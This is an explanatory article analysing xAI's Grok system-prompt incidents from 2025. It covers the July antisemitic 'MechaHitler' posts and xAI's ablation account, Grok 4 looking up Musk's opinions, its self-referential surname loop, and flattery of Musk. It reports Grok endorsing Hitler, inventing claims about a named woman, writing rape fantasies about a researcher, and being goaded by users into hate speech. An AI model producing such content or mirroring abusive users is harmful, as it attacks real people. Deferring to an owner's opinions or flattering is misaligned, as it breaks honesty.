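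xAI presumably has records that would narrow this down. The change log should show which account made the edit, when, and what it added, and access logs might show how it avoided review. Neither would settle whose idea it was, since an engineer can type in someone else's sentence. For that one would need the messages between Musk and xAI staff on 13 and 14 May, or testimony from the person who made the change. Grok's opinion is no substitute. It told CNBC that the instruction probably reflected Musk's influence, and when Marlow Stern of Rolling Stone asked whether the rogue employee was Musk, it replied, "I highly doubt it."

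Neither these records nor the editor's name seems to have become public. The most relevant later evidence is a New York Times analysis from September 2025. According to The Decoder, it found that xAI had repeatedly adjusted Grok to favour conservative positions, sometimes in direct response to Musk's complaints. That makes it more plausible that someone changed the prompt in May because Grok had contradicted Musk, but it doesn't show that he asked for the change.

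## July 2025: the antisemitic posts and the 16-hour update

In May, xAI had promised new checks to stop employees from changing Grok's prompt without review. On a Tuesday less than eight weeks later, the @grok bot repeated neo-Nazi memes about Jewish surnames, recommended Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", after a villain in the video game Wolfenstein 3D. xAI said that a code update had accidentally put old, discarded instructions back into the prompt. This time it did not blame an employee, nor did it blame the new instructions it had published the weekend before.

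Musk had been complaining about Grok for weeks. In June, Grok wrote in reply to a user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk said Grok was "parroting legacy media" and vowed to change it, although the answer was correct, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). He also asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to train Grok on. Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) reports that the suggestions included Holocaust denial.

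### From the announcement to the apology

In Pacific time, events ran as follows:

- Friday 4 July: Musk announces that xAI has "improved @Grok significantly" and that users should notice a difference.
- Saturday 5 July: Grok tells a user that Jewish people "dominate leadership" in Hollywood studios, Axios reports.
- Sunday 6 July: xAI adds two instructions to the published prompt. Grok is to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they are well substantiated. NPR gives the day as Sunday, but Lucas Hansen of CivAI, whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, puts the change on Monday.
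- Monday 7 July, about 11 p.m.: The code update goes live, according to xAI.
- Tuesday 8 July, 7:53 a.m.: Fortune publishes Quiroz-Gutierrez's article on Grok's rightward tilt, which has nothing about Hitler or Jewish surnames.
- Tuesday morning: xAI notices "undesired responses" and starts to investigate.
- Tuesday, hour unknown: xAI removes the "politically incorrect" line from the prompt.
- Tuesday, about 3 p.m.: Grok calls its earlier posts "an unacceptable error from an earlier model iteration", according to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*
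- Tuesday, 3:13 p.m.: xAI disables the bot on X.
- Tuesday, about 4 p.m.: Grok's account announces that xAI is removing the posts and has acted "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X".
- Wednesday 9 July: Musk writes that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts". That night xAI releases Grok 4, as planned before the incident.
- Friday 11 July, late at night: xAI apologizes and explains the fault. Many accounts date the statement 12 July.
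- Saturday 12 July: Musk writes that he has spent hours trying to fix Grok's behaviour through the system prompt, without success.

xAI said the update was active for 16 hours. Counting from 11 p.m. on Monday gives 3 p.m. on Tuesday, 13 minutes before the company switched the bot off. So the 16 hours seem to have ended because xAI stopped the replies, not because it had found the bad instructions and taken them out. NPR's account is slightly different: the bot first stopped answering in text, went on posting images for a while and then stopped that too. The time xAI gave is presumably for the first of these steps.

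xAI did not say when on Tuesday morning it noticed the problem, but the bot stayed online for at least another three hours and 13 minutes. If staff noticed at 8 a.m., it was more than seven hours. In a screenshot in Gizmodo's *‘Round Them Up’*, a user asks Grok for more examples of Jewish wrongdoing in a post stamped 12:25 p.m., and Grok supplies them. The exchange began a little under three hours before the shutdown if the stamp shows Pacific time, or a little under six if it shows Eastern. xAI could have shut the bot off immediately, but it chose to keep it running during those hours while it investigated.

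### What Grok posted

In the best-known exchange, a user posted a screenshot of a woman from a video and asked, "who is this lady?" Grok said she was Cindy Steinberg, a "radical leftist" who was celebrating the deaths of white children in that week's floods in Texas, and added, "and that surname? Every damn time, as they say." Neo-Nazis on X use that phrase when a Jewish name appears in a post, to suggest that Jews are behind whatever the post is about.

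Almost everything in the reply was false. NPR found what appears to be the same video on TikTok as early as 2021, and the X account that Grok tagged seems to have no connection to the woman. According to Czopek, a troll account under the name Cindy Steinberg had called the dead children "future fascists". Grok's reply linked that remark to a picture of an unrelated woman. CBS News reports that when users pointed out the mistake, Grok's replies acknowledged it several times, but Grok continued to post antisemitic remarks about Steinberg, sometimes in the same conversation.

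Another user then asked which 20th-century figure would be best suited to deal with "this problem", and Grok answered that it was Hitler, "no question". When another asked what Hitler would do, Grok described rounding people up, stripping their rights and sending them to camps, and called this effective. Marcus reports in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI echoes antisemitic tropes after latest ‘politically incorrect’ update* that users also got Grok to write "Heil Hitler" and to mock the Anti-Defamation League, an American group that monitors antisemitism. Grok also wrote detailed fantasies about raping Will Stancil, a policy researcher in Minnesota, at the request of people who disliked him.

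X deleted many of the posts, and no full count exists. In a letter to Musk (U.S. Senate, 2025), fourteen senators and two House members wrote that Grok had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour. They didn't specify the trope (presumably "every damn time"), the hour, or who had counted.

A hundred posts in an hour is a lot of hate speech, but it was probably a small share of what Grok wrote. In late August, Grok was posting about 26,000 replies an hour. If it posted a quarter as many in July, which is only a guess, the trope appeared in fewer than two of every hundred replies during that hour. Someone at xAI who read a few dozen replies at random could have missed it.

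### The instructions that came back

xAI's statement, which Grok's account posted, was much fuller than the one in May. The company located the fault in "an upstream code path", meaning code that runs before the text reaches the model and helps to assemble the prompt. This code still contained a set of deprecated instructions, which xAI no longer used but had not deleted. The update of 7 July triggered an action that appended them to the bot's prompt. Grok then received the current instructions and the old ones together, and had no way to tell that xAI had meant to retire half of them.

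xAI printed the appended text, which has eleven instructions, six of them general and five under the heading "Formatting". Several are harmless, such as replying in the language of the post and making clear when an answer is a guess. Others resemble instructions xAI had used openly. Grok was to be "extremely skeptical" and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media, as in the bot's prompt from May. It was also to be "maximally based" and to leave out links and citations. That last rule sat badly with the published prompt, which allowed politically incorrect claims only if they were well substantiated, because readers could no longer see what the substantiation was.

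xAI said it had deleted the appended instructions, rewritten the system around them, and simulated the threads that had gone wrong to check that the replies were now acceptable. It also reported adding monitoring tools and pre-release checks, and said it would publish the bot's new prompt. It said nothing more about the measure "to ban hate speech before Grok posts" that the account had announced on Tuesday. The measure sounds like a filter on finished replies, which would have been useful whatever had caused the posts.

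### The ablations

To find out which of the old instructions had caused Grok's misbehavior, xAI ran what it called "multiple ablations and experiments". An ablation might involve removing one instruction at a time and checking how the replies change. In an invented example, engineers rerun 200 threads in which Grok misbehaved, and with all eleven instructions in the prompt, 60 of the new replies are hateful. Removing only the rule against links leaves 59 hateful replies, while removing only the rule about matching the tone of the post leaves 15. The larger drop would lead the engineers to blame the tone rule.

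In the passage that Willison reproduces, xAI named three "operative lines":

- Grok speaks bluntly and is "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- Grok works out the "tone, context and language" of the post and matches them in its reply.
- Grok answers "just like a human" and in an engaging way, without repeating what the original post already contains.

xAI attributed two effects to the lines as a group. They made Grok set aside its "core values" in some cases so that its reply would be engaging, and they made it reinforce whatever leanings users had already shown in a thread, including hate speech. Only the tone instruction got an effect of its own. Because of it, xAI wrote, Grok put consistency with the earlier posts ahead of answering responsibly or refusing. The company did not separately describe what the line about offending people did, though its likely contribution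 is easy to guess: it removed a reason to hold back.

This mechanism is plausible, and its effect would grow as a thread went on. Suppose a user posts a joke about Jews and asks Grok for its opinion. A model instructed to match the tone makes a similar joke. That reply is now part of the thread, so when the next user tags Grok, the model reads two such jokes, one of them its own. The Hitler exchange looks similar, with each question building on Grok's last answer and each answer going further than the one before.

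However, the evidence that the three lines caused the bad replies is thin because xAI published no numbers. It didn't report how many threads it replayed, what it counted as a bad reply, or how often each line produced one. It also didn't say whether it had removed the lines only one at a time. That method can miss causes because some of the eleven instructions overlap. For example, "maximally based" and "not afraid to offend" mean nearly the same thing. If either is enough to produce bad replies, removing only one changes little, so engineers have to remove both to see their effect.

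The statement also quoted the instructions carelessly. The first line xAI blamed reads "You tell like it is" in the list of appended instructions but "You tell it like it is" in the list of blamed ones. xAI also quoted an instruction to "follow the tone and context", a phrase that isn't in the appended text. Anyone repeating the experiment needs the exact text, though these slips don't discredit the finding.

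### The line xAI removed first

The "politically incorrect" line that xAI removed on 8 July is not among the three, and xAI didn't mention its removal in the statement. Most outsiders had blamed that line before the statement came out. Willison's best guess on 10 July was that the line and its companion about media bias were the cause. Two days later he added a note that xAI had blamed different text, which was missing from the public record of its prompts.

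xAI removed the line on Tuesday as a hotfix based on the same guess. If it did so before 3:13 p.m., the fix evidently failed, because the company still had to switch the bot off. If it did so afterwards, the removal was a precaution. xAI had changed the public part of the prompt, while the instructions it later blamed were somewhere else. It restored the line a week later, so it must have decided the line was safe.

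The ablations don't prove that the line was harmless, though. As xAI described them, they were meant to find which of the appended instructions were responsible. Those instructions were added to a prompt that had already been telling Grok for a day or more to distrust the media and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Telling Grok not to avoid such claims might have a much larger effect when another instruction has it match the tone of a neo-Nazi.

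To separate the effects of the new published lines from those of the old appended lines, xAI would have needed to replay the same threads under four prompts: the one from before the weekend, that prompt with the published lines, that prompt with the appended lines, and that prompt with both. If the third prompt produced as many hateful replies as the fourth, the published lines would not be to blame. xAI may have run this test, but it did not report doing so.

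According to The Decoder, The New York Times compared Grok's answers to 41 political questions over time and found that prompt changes such as the "politically incorrect" line moved the answers to the right, especially on government and economics. The published edit therefore had an effect. But the tests didn't reproduce threads in which users egged Grok on, and a rightward shift on economics doesn't explain its praise for Hitler.

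A third part of the weekend's edit got less attention. Wyatt Walls, the X user who had found the February line, pointed out that two days before the Hitler posts, xAI had also removed instructions telling Grok to be cautious about X posts and web search results. xAI said a fault had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", but deliberately removing those warnings could also have that effect.

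### Too compliant

Musk gave the first explanation on 9 July, writing that Grok had been "too eager to please and be manipulated, essentially." This fits much of what happened. Gizmodo shows an account called "Aryan Awakening" asking Grok about "the solution" and getting the kind of answer its user wanted, and NPR reports that neo-Nazi accounts goaded Grok into recommending a second Holocaust.

It is also close to xAI's later statement, since a model that has to reflect the tone of every post will be compliant. But "manipulated" suggests that users were to blame for tricking Grok into something it was not supposed to do, whereas according to the statement, Grok was following xAI's instructions.

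The historian Angus Johnston objected that Grok had also raised antisemitic content in threads where nobody else had. If so, neither manipulation nor mirroring fully explains the posts. The reporting supports him. The question "who is this lady?" didn't call for a remark about surnames, and Engadget's *Grok sure seems antisemitic after its recent update* describes Grok bringing up Steinberg unprompted in other posts, including the one that invoked Hitler. Engadget repeated the point after xAI's apology.

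xAI has two possible answers to this. The first is that the assembled prompt contains more than the thread. Grok searches X before it replies, and users noticed that it seemed to be drawing on far-right troll accounts. A search for Steinberg on that Tuesday would have returned plenty of people writing "every damn time", and Grok could have matched the tone of those posts instead of the user's. Posts on X can also contain hidden text, so a screenshot of a polite question doesn't prove that Grok received nothing else. But xAI described the mirroring as a response to posts "in the same X thread", which is narrower than this defence requires.

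The second answer, which xAI didn't give, is in the appended instructions. The first of the eleven required Grok to mention any news, backstory or world event related to the post. The floods were the biggest news in the country that week, so Grok would bring them up in threads where nobody had asked about them. Once it had read the Steinberg posts, it might well treat those posts as part of the story. This would explain the subject's spread from thread to thread better than any of the three lines xAI blamed, but it doesn't explain why Grok took the trolls' side.

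### Garbage in the model

Musk gave a second, different explanation in posts on 12 July, which Maginative (2025) reproduces. He wrote that it was "surprisingly hard" to avoid both a "woke" Grok and MechaHitler. He said he had spent several hours on the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", and the next model would be better. The foundation model comes out of the first and largest stage of training, on huge amounts of text.

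Hours earlier, xAI had told the public that the fault was "independent of the underlying language model". The two statements contradict each other less than they seem to. xAI was explaining what had changed on the night of 7 July, when nobody retrained the model, and Musk was describing how hard it is to give Grok the politics he wants by editing its instructions. Even so, his remark undermines xAI's reassurance about the model. If people who knew exactly what to avoid spent hours on the prompt and still could not keep Grok away from the MechaHitler persona, the tendency was in the weights and would have remained after xAI deleted the eleven instructions.

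Outside experts mostly took a similar view. The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, thought it "very credulous" to attribute everything to a prompt, because a small edit would not make other companies' models express Nazi views. He may be right, but he offered no test, though one would have been easy to run once xAI had published the text. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that he wasn't surprised, because developers first train these models on unfiltered text from the internet. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, thought the prompt mattered more and told Czopek that "a single sentence can fundamentally change" how a chatbot responds.

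The private versions of Grok reportedly stayed normal on 8 July, even though they would share any fault in the weights. This suggests that the prompt was at least the trigger, although people on X were also trying much harder to provoke the bot.

The range of Grok's targets also suggests that the cause was its instructions rather than retraining. In Polish it swore at the prime minister, Donald Tusk, but it also attacked the right-wing opposition. In Turkish it insulted both President Erdoğan and Atatürk, the founder of the secular republic. If retraining had given Grok fixed extremist views, its targets would probably have been more consistent. A model instructed to match its users' tone and not to worry about offence would insult whomever they wanted.

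### Offensive posts from before the update

Grok's reply about Hollywood is the hardest evidence for xAI to explain, because Axios dates it to 5 July, more than two days before the code update. Gizmodo had also noted antisemitic posts from that weekend. The appended instructions cannot have caused these posts unless xAI got the date of the update wrong.

The Hollywood reply was milder than what followed. The user had asked a leading question about whether a particular group ran Hollywood and put subversive themes into films, and Grok attributed part of its answer to "critics". On Tuesday, 8 July, it volunteered such claims without attributing them to anyone. Gizmodo judged Tuesday's posts "much, much higher" on the scale than the Hollywood reply. So something probably changed between the weekend and Tuesday, as xAI maintained, but it made an existing problem worse.

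The cause of the weekend's posts is unclear. If xAI added the "politically incorrect" line on Sunday, that line can't explain a reply from Saturday. But the line may have been live before it appeared in public, since Willison describes xAI's publication of its prompts as a manual process. Musk also announced on 4 July that Grok had improved, and the cause may instead be that change, which xAI has never specified. Grok told the journalist Jane Coaston that its candour about "every damn time" had "kicked in with my July 5 update", but a chatbot's statements about its own updates are unreliable.

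Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council, cited by Axios, said on Tuesday that Grok had already used the phrase hundreds of times and that this was not new. He blamed "the prompts Musk put in a few days ago". xAI's explanation is very doubtful if most of those uses came before 11 p.m. on Monday, but strongly supported if nearly all of them came afterwards. X could settle this by counting Grok's uses of the phrase for each hour from 4 to 8 July, including deleted posts, but neither X nor xAI has released such a count.

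xAI's account still deserves more credit than its statement in May. It gave times, printed the instructions, and admitted that its own text had caused the posts. It was also convenient. Leftover code is an accident, whereas the weekend's edits were a policy that Musk had announced with some pride, and in the statement xAI discussed only the accident. The likeliest reading is that the old instructions turned a bad weekend into a disastrous Tuesday, with help from a model that had absorbed a lot of this material and perhaps from the new published lines as well.

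### Consequences

A Turkish court ordered Grok content blocked after Grok insulted Erdoğan. Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, said he would report xAI to the European Commission so it could investigate whether Grok's posts about Polish politicians broke the EU's rules for online platforms. Linda Yaccarino resigned as head of X on 9 July, a day after users got Grok to write sexual comments about her, but she gave no reason and may have planned to leave anyway.

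xAI lost a planned partnership with the US government after the MechaHitler posts, 404 Media reports. The deal would have given Grok access to staff at the General Services Administration, the agency that buys for the rest of the government. But that same month xAI announced a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million, and the General Services Administration later agreed to offer Grok to federal agencies for 42 cents.

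## Later prompt edits: Grok 4, political answers and praise of Musk

xAI released Grok 4 on the night of 9 July, a day after it had switched off the @grok bot over the antisemitic posts. Within a week, users had found two new faults. Grok 4 could give its surname as "MechaHitler", and when people asked for its opinion, it sometimes looked up Elon Musk's first. No line in the published prompt asked for either, so xAI could not fix them by taking something out. On 15 July it announced that it had changed the prompts.

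### How the MechaHitler name came back

Grok has no surname. According to xAI's statement, which Willison (2025) reproduces, when asked for its surname, Grok 4 searched the internet, and its searches picked up "a viral meme" in which it called itself MechaHitler.

The meme came from xAI's own bot, which had used the name on 8 July. Users shared screenshots, and news sites put the name in their headlines. X deleted many of the posts but had no control over the articles about them. Grok 4 was a new model, and the old instructions were gone by then, but a search for Grok's name in the following week would have returned a lot of that coverage. Grok 4 evidently treated reports of a malfunction as fact about itself.

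Grok can also enter this loop without a question about surnames, because its old replies remain in threads on X and the bot's software fetches threads before it answers. xAI seems to have noticed this wider risk. For an experiment in *Don't Change My View*, Kröger and Barkett (2025) took the Grok 4 prompt from xAI's GitHub page. That prompt also includes an instruction to reject Grok's own earlier vulgar output when it appears in search results.

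### Why Grok 4 looked up Musk's posts

Willison asked Grok 4 to say in one word whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Its reasoning log showed that it searched X for posts "from:elonmusk" that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) lists similar searches on abortion, immigration and the First Amendment.

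According to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily, the news agency asked Grok whom it supported for mayor of New York. Grok checked the polls, then Musk's posts, and found that the latest ones didn't mention the race. It still judged the candidates by their fit with Musk, and said Zohran Mamdani's plan for a $30 minimum wage "could conflict with Elon's vision". In most of AFP's tests, though, Grok did not refer to Musk.

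The wording of a question greatly changed Grok's answers. When a user asked "Who should one support" instead of "Who do you support," Grok gave a longer answer with a range of sources and a table of arguments. When asked about the best type of mango, it did not check Musk's views.

xAI's explanation was that Grok 4 reasoned that an AI has no opinions, remembered that xAI had made it, and searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to "align itself with the company". Willison had guessed much the same from outside. The explanation fits the tests, since only a question addressed to "you" requires the model to work out whose opinion it should give. The prompt itself pointed elsewhere: on controversial subjects, it told Grok to look for sources representing all sides.

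### The instructions xAI added

By 13 July a developer had added a comment about the Musk searches to the prompt file. According to The Decoder, the developer called the behaviour "not the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and wrote that a fix to the underlying model was "in the works". In February xAI had likewise added a sentence to the prompt to patch the death-penalty answers while it looked for a permanent fix.

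The patch followed two days later. One new instruction requires responses to "stem from your independent analysis", not from the stated beliefs of "past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". If asked about such preferences, Grok is to give its own reasoned view. This blocks two steps in the reasoning xAI had described, because Grok is now told that it has a view to give and that it can't substitute the views of the company or its owner. "Past Grok" also covers the bot's posts of 8 July.

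xAI put the other instruction, which deals with the surname, in a separate file for Grok 4. It applies to any question about Grok's "identity, behavior, or preferences". Grok is to distrust what third parties on the web and X write about it, "represent the identity you already know", and avoid searching. xAI later added "even when asked" to the end. Without those words, a user could have got round the rule by telling Grok to search for its surname, because the model normally runs searches that users request.

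This second instruction helps keep Grok from repeating false stories about itself, but it also cuts Grok off from true ones. "Behavior" is a broad word, and a user who asks Grok 4 what went wrong on 8 July is asking about Grok's behaviour. xAI had finished training the model before the incident became news, so without a search Grok 4 can only decline or guess.

Both instructions address the faults directly and may well have worked, but xAI published no figures on how often Grok 4 consulted Musk before and after the change. As the comment of 13 July acknowledged, neither instruction removes the tendency from the model's weights.

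### When the "politically incorrect" line left and returned

While xAI was adding these instructions, it also restored the permission that most outsiders had blamed for the antisemitic posts. Accounts of this change are hard to reconcile because they use "Grok" to mean different products.

The line first went into the @grok bot's prompt over the 4 July weekend. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, reproduced later changes to the "Ask Grok" prompt, evidently the bot's, with GitHub's identifier for each change. Their introduction wrongly attributes the July hate speech to "unauthorized changes", which was xAI's explanation for the May incident, but this doesn't affect the excerpts. For Grok 4, the best evidence comes from The Decoder and from MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated*, both of which quoted the published prompt.

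| Date given | Product | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | @grok bot | xAI deletes the line | Neumann and colleagues |
| 9–11 July | Grok 4 | The line is in the new model's prompt | The Decoder |
| 12 July | @grok bot | xAI adds a reworded permission | Neumann and colleagues |
| 15 July | Public Grok | xAI brings back an earlier prompt with the permission | The Decoder, citing The New York Times |
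| After the 15 July patch | Grok 4 | The line is still in the prompt | MediaPost |

Press reports put the deletion on Tuesday 8 July. Time zones probably explain the difference, because Neumann and Pi work in Germany, where Wednesday began at 3 p.m. on Tuesday in California. If so, xAI deleted the line at 3 p.m. or later and had at most 13 minutes to see whether the deletion worked before it disabled the bot at 3:13. The deletion time is for the published copy of the prompt, though, and xAI may have changed the live prompt earlier.

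The Decoder reports that xAI had removed the permission from the prompt for Grok 3, the older model, but that Grok 4's prompt still had it. xAI had removed the line from Grok 3, either as a precaution or as a failed fix, the day before it launched Grok 4.

Under the wording of 12 July, the bot's response "can be politically incorrect as long as it is well substantiated", and the bot is "not afraid to make fair and rational criticisms". The Times's later date, as The Decoder gives it, suggests that the bot had no such permission until 15 July. Most likely, xAI restored the permission in new words over the weekend, then replaced that weekend prompt with an older one on the 15th. This would fit with another change in the edit that added the "independent analysis" line on the 15th, when xAI removed a passage describing Grok's "fantastic sense of dry humor" and its tolerance of vulgarity. If so,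 the bot went without the permission for about three days, not a week.

xAI does not seem to have given a reason for bringing it back. Its apology had blamed other instructions, which made the return possible without explaining why the company wanted it. The closest thing to a justification is a qualification in the prompts it published after the apology. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* quotes a version that requires politically incorrect claims to rest on "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". That might help with an answer about crime statistics. It would do less for a remark about somebody's surname, which is an insult and makes no claim that evidence could support.

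### What The New York Times measured

The New York Times's comparison of xAI's old prompts, published in September 2025, is the most thorough outside test of these edits. Reporters used the API to send Grok 41 political questions from an ideology survey by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. They analysed thousands of responses, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025). If they compared five prompts, even 2,000 responses would give about ten per question for each prompt, which is far better evidence than a screenshot.

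By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, mainly those about government and the economy. About a third of the answers, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, had moved to the left, according to a Times passage in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). That means at least 21 answers moved right and about 14 moved left, leaving at most six or seven unchanged.

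The Decoder describes the social answers differently, saying Grok "still leaned left" on them, which could mean that xAI's edits had no effect there. According to the Times passage, those answers moved in the opposite direction from the one Musk wanted. The heise online article *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* supports the Times account and adds that the difference between subject areas had grown.

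heise online reports that the answers had become more conservative since May, except that an update immediately after the antisemitic posts moved them sharply to the left, a shift xAI reversed a few days later. This fits the history of the "politically incorrect" permission fairly well, since xAI deleted it from the bot's prompt on 8 July and restored a version of it by about 11 or 12 July. But xAI changed other lines in the same days. For example, on 11 July it told Grok not to "blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media", which could account for some of the movement.

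Two much-quoted answers from Grok concern the number of genders. Under the 8 July prompt, Grok said the number was "potentially infinite". Under the 11 July prompt, it called that idea "subjective fluff" and said there were two. This shift to the right ran against the general pattern for social questions, so these two answers alone would give the wrong impression of how the rest changed.

In the other example, recounted by New England Public Media (2025), a user on X asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would "fix that by morning". Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, a favourite theme of Musk's. The speed of the change suggests that xAI edited the prompt or something else it could change overnight, and the sequence of events makes a connection with Musk's complaint very likely.

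It is unclear why the social answers moved left. Instructions to distrust the media and think independently may make a model rely more on its training, which may have left it with fairly liberal views on abortion or discrimination. The same instructions might have brought out different views on economics. The Times took the result as a sign of the limits on what Musk could do, which seems fair. He could change individual answers quickly, but a general instruction also changed answers he had not been thinking about.

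Accounts differ on Grok's eventual political leaning. Digital Watch's *Musk’s influence puts Grok at the centre of AI bias debate* reports that later edits brought it back closer to neutral, whereas heise online emphasizes the rightward drift since May. Both can be right if the drift peaked on 11 July.

### Telling prompt changes from model changes

The Times's method separates the two causes as long as the model stays the same. "Unprompted Grok" gave more neutral answers, which also suggests that the prompt made a difference.

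The method does not recreate Grok's past behavior, although The Decoder suggests that it effectively does. The public was using Grok 3 in May, and xAI released Grok 4 in July. Running the May prompt on a later model shows how the prompt affects that model, but Grok 3 might have responded differently. If the Times instead ran each prompt on the model in use at the time, the comparison would reflect changes in both the prompt and the model.

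The test also compared whole prompts, and xAI had made several changes at once over the 4 July weekend, so it measures only their combined effect. Separating the effects would require removing the changes one at a time and asking the same 41 questions again.

Model changes can be large. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* compared answers on abortion from Grok 3, collected in February 2026, with answers from Grok 4.3, collected that July. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8 percent of its answers to the opening question and to the first message pressing it for a view. Grok 4.3 took one in answer to the opening question for 34 percent of strongly liberal users. By then xAI had withdrawn Grok 3, so nobody outside the company can run the old prompts on it to check the Times's results.

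Researchers can still detect that something has changed without knowing what it is. Kröger and Barkett adapted a statistical test to do this. They asked a model the same five questions many times on two occasions and converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They then measured how far apart the two sets were on average. To find out whether chance could explain the distance, they repeatedly shuffled the answers between the sets and counted how often the shuffled sets were at least as far apart.

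For Grok 4, researchers compared xAI's published prompt with a copy they had altered to give the model a conservative Christian outlook. The test flagged all 37 comparisons in which the prompts differed and none of the 13 in which they were the same. This is a strong result, but for only one, rather heavy-handed alteration. Earlier work on the method found that even spelling mistakes in a prompt can trigger the test, and a new model would also trigger it. Researchers can therefore use the test to decide when to investigate, but they need other evidence to find the cause.

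Comparing the website with the API can provide some of that evidence. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) tested Grok 4 in October 2025 with a prompt about ethnonationalist pseudo-science, which Grok 4 answered with a score. Higher scores meant more validation. On the website, the scores ranged from 10 to 92 and averaged 33. Two weeks later, they were all between 70 and 75. The average score through the API stayed at 24.8 over the same period, so the change was probably in the website's configuration and not in weights that both versions shared. xAI documented no change. On 7 November, Musk reposted a claim, attributed to sources inside the company, that it had updated Grok's system prompts.

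A prompt edit is a good explanation for that jump, but a change of model could also explain it. xAI was quietly testing Grok 4.1 on live traffic from 1 to 14 November. If the second round of answers dates from those two weeks, some or all of them may have come from the new model, even though the website still showed Grok 4.

### Praise of Musk in November 2025

The same uncertainty applies to the next public embarrassment. Around the time xAI announced Grok 4.1 on 17 November, users found that when they asked Grok to describe Musk or compare him with other famous people, it praised him extravagantly and in one case ranked him as the world's top human. Musk said users had manipulated Grok through "adversarial prompting", which means wording a request to push a model into a bad answer.

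Some users were trying to get the silliest comparison they could. After the first screenshots spread, people had every reason to ask about increasingly unlikely contests and post only the funniest results. Early testers had also found Grok 4.1 more "eager to please" than its predecessor, and such a model is easier to steer toward the answer a user wants.

Musk's account is weak as a full explanation, though, because asking a chatbot to compare two people is an ordinary request and doesn't explain why Grok flattered Musk in particular. An easy test would have been to send the same questions with another billionaire's name in place of Musk's. If Grok had praised Jeff Bezos just as warmly, the main problem would have been sycophancy towards users. If it had done so only for Musk, something in the model, the prompt or the search results was favouring him, whatever users intended.

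xAI does not appear to have identified a prompt edit as either the cause or the cure. The reported update of early November is a possible cause, but a repost by Musk doesn't reveal which lines xAI changed. The new model is at least as plausible, since the praise appeared around its release and xAI had trained it with more attention to personality and emotional tone. Nor would the July patch necessarily have prevented the praise. It told Grok not to borrow its opinions from Musk, which leaves it free to form a very high opinion of him.

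### The image-editing scandal

xAI handled the scandal of December 2025 and January 2026, in which users had Grok put women and children in photographs into bikinis or transparent clothing, mainly by restricting the feature and not through announced prompt edits. It limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, then said it would stop edits that put real people in revealing clothing and block such images where they are illegal. US users could still make them in the Grok app after that announcement, The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* found.

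## The public prompt repository: what it showed and what it missed

xAI opened its prompt repository on GitHub on 15 May 2025, as part of its response to the "white genocide" replies. GitHub keeps every past version of a file, with the date of each change and the exact words added or removed. In February users had needed to coax Grok's instructions out of Grok itself, and now anyone could look them up. Few companies offered this. The Verge reported in *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* (2025) that, of the major AI companies it checked, xAI and Anthropic were among the only ones to have made their prompts public.

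### What xAI posted

*grok-prompts*, a listing on the open-source project tracker SourcePulse, describes files for the Grok 3 chat assistant, DeepSearch, the button that explains a post and the @grok bot. xAI later added prompts for Grok 4. By November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that the repository also included the text xAI puts in front of prompts sent through the API.

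That last item is useful because business customers may not know that a company adds anything to the instructions they write. In August 2025 Simon Willison found that OpenAI's API was giving GPT-5 the current date in a hidden prompt. As he recounts in *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, another user then extracted what appeared to be the rest, including a setting for how wordy the answers should be. Willison could not confirm the text and wished OpenAI would document it.

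xAI staff had to update the repository by hand, so a commit (GitHub's term for a recorded change) shows when xAI posted a prompt, which may be before or after Grok began using it. A gap between commits could mean that the prompts had not changed or that nobody had posted the changes. In late October 2025, xAI's GitHub page listed the last update as 2 September. It also listed 25 open proposals from the public for changes to the files.

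Updates seem to have stopped soon afterwards. At the end of May 2026, SourcePulse listed the last commit as six months old, which dates it to around November 2025. The listing's general summary describes the repository as "actively updated", but the commit date is better evidence. The last update may have included a prompt for Grok 4.1, which xAI announced on 17 November. It can't have covered Grok 4.6, which the company released in August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026).

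There seem to be no reports of a later update. Willison wrote in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (April 2026) that Anthropic was the only major lab that publishes the prompts for its chat products. He had followed xAI's repository closely the previous summer, so he had probably stopped counting it. Unless xAI has resumed posting unnoticed, the repository is now a record of 2025 and of little use for checking the current Grok.

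### What outsiders learned from it

The repository was most useful in July 2025. xAI added the "politically incorrect" line on Sunday 6 July, and on Tuesday morning, while the bot was still running, Fortune published an article about Grok's rightward tilt that discussed the change. Because the repository showed the wording, nobody had to wonder whether Grok had invented it, as they had with the instruction that Zeynep Tufekci extracted in May.

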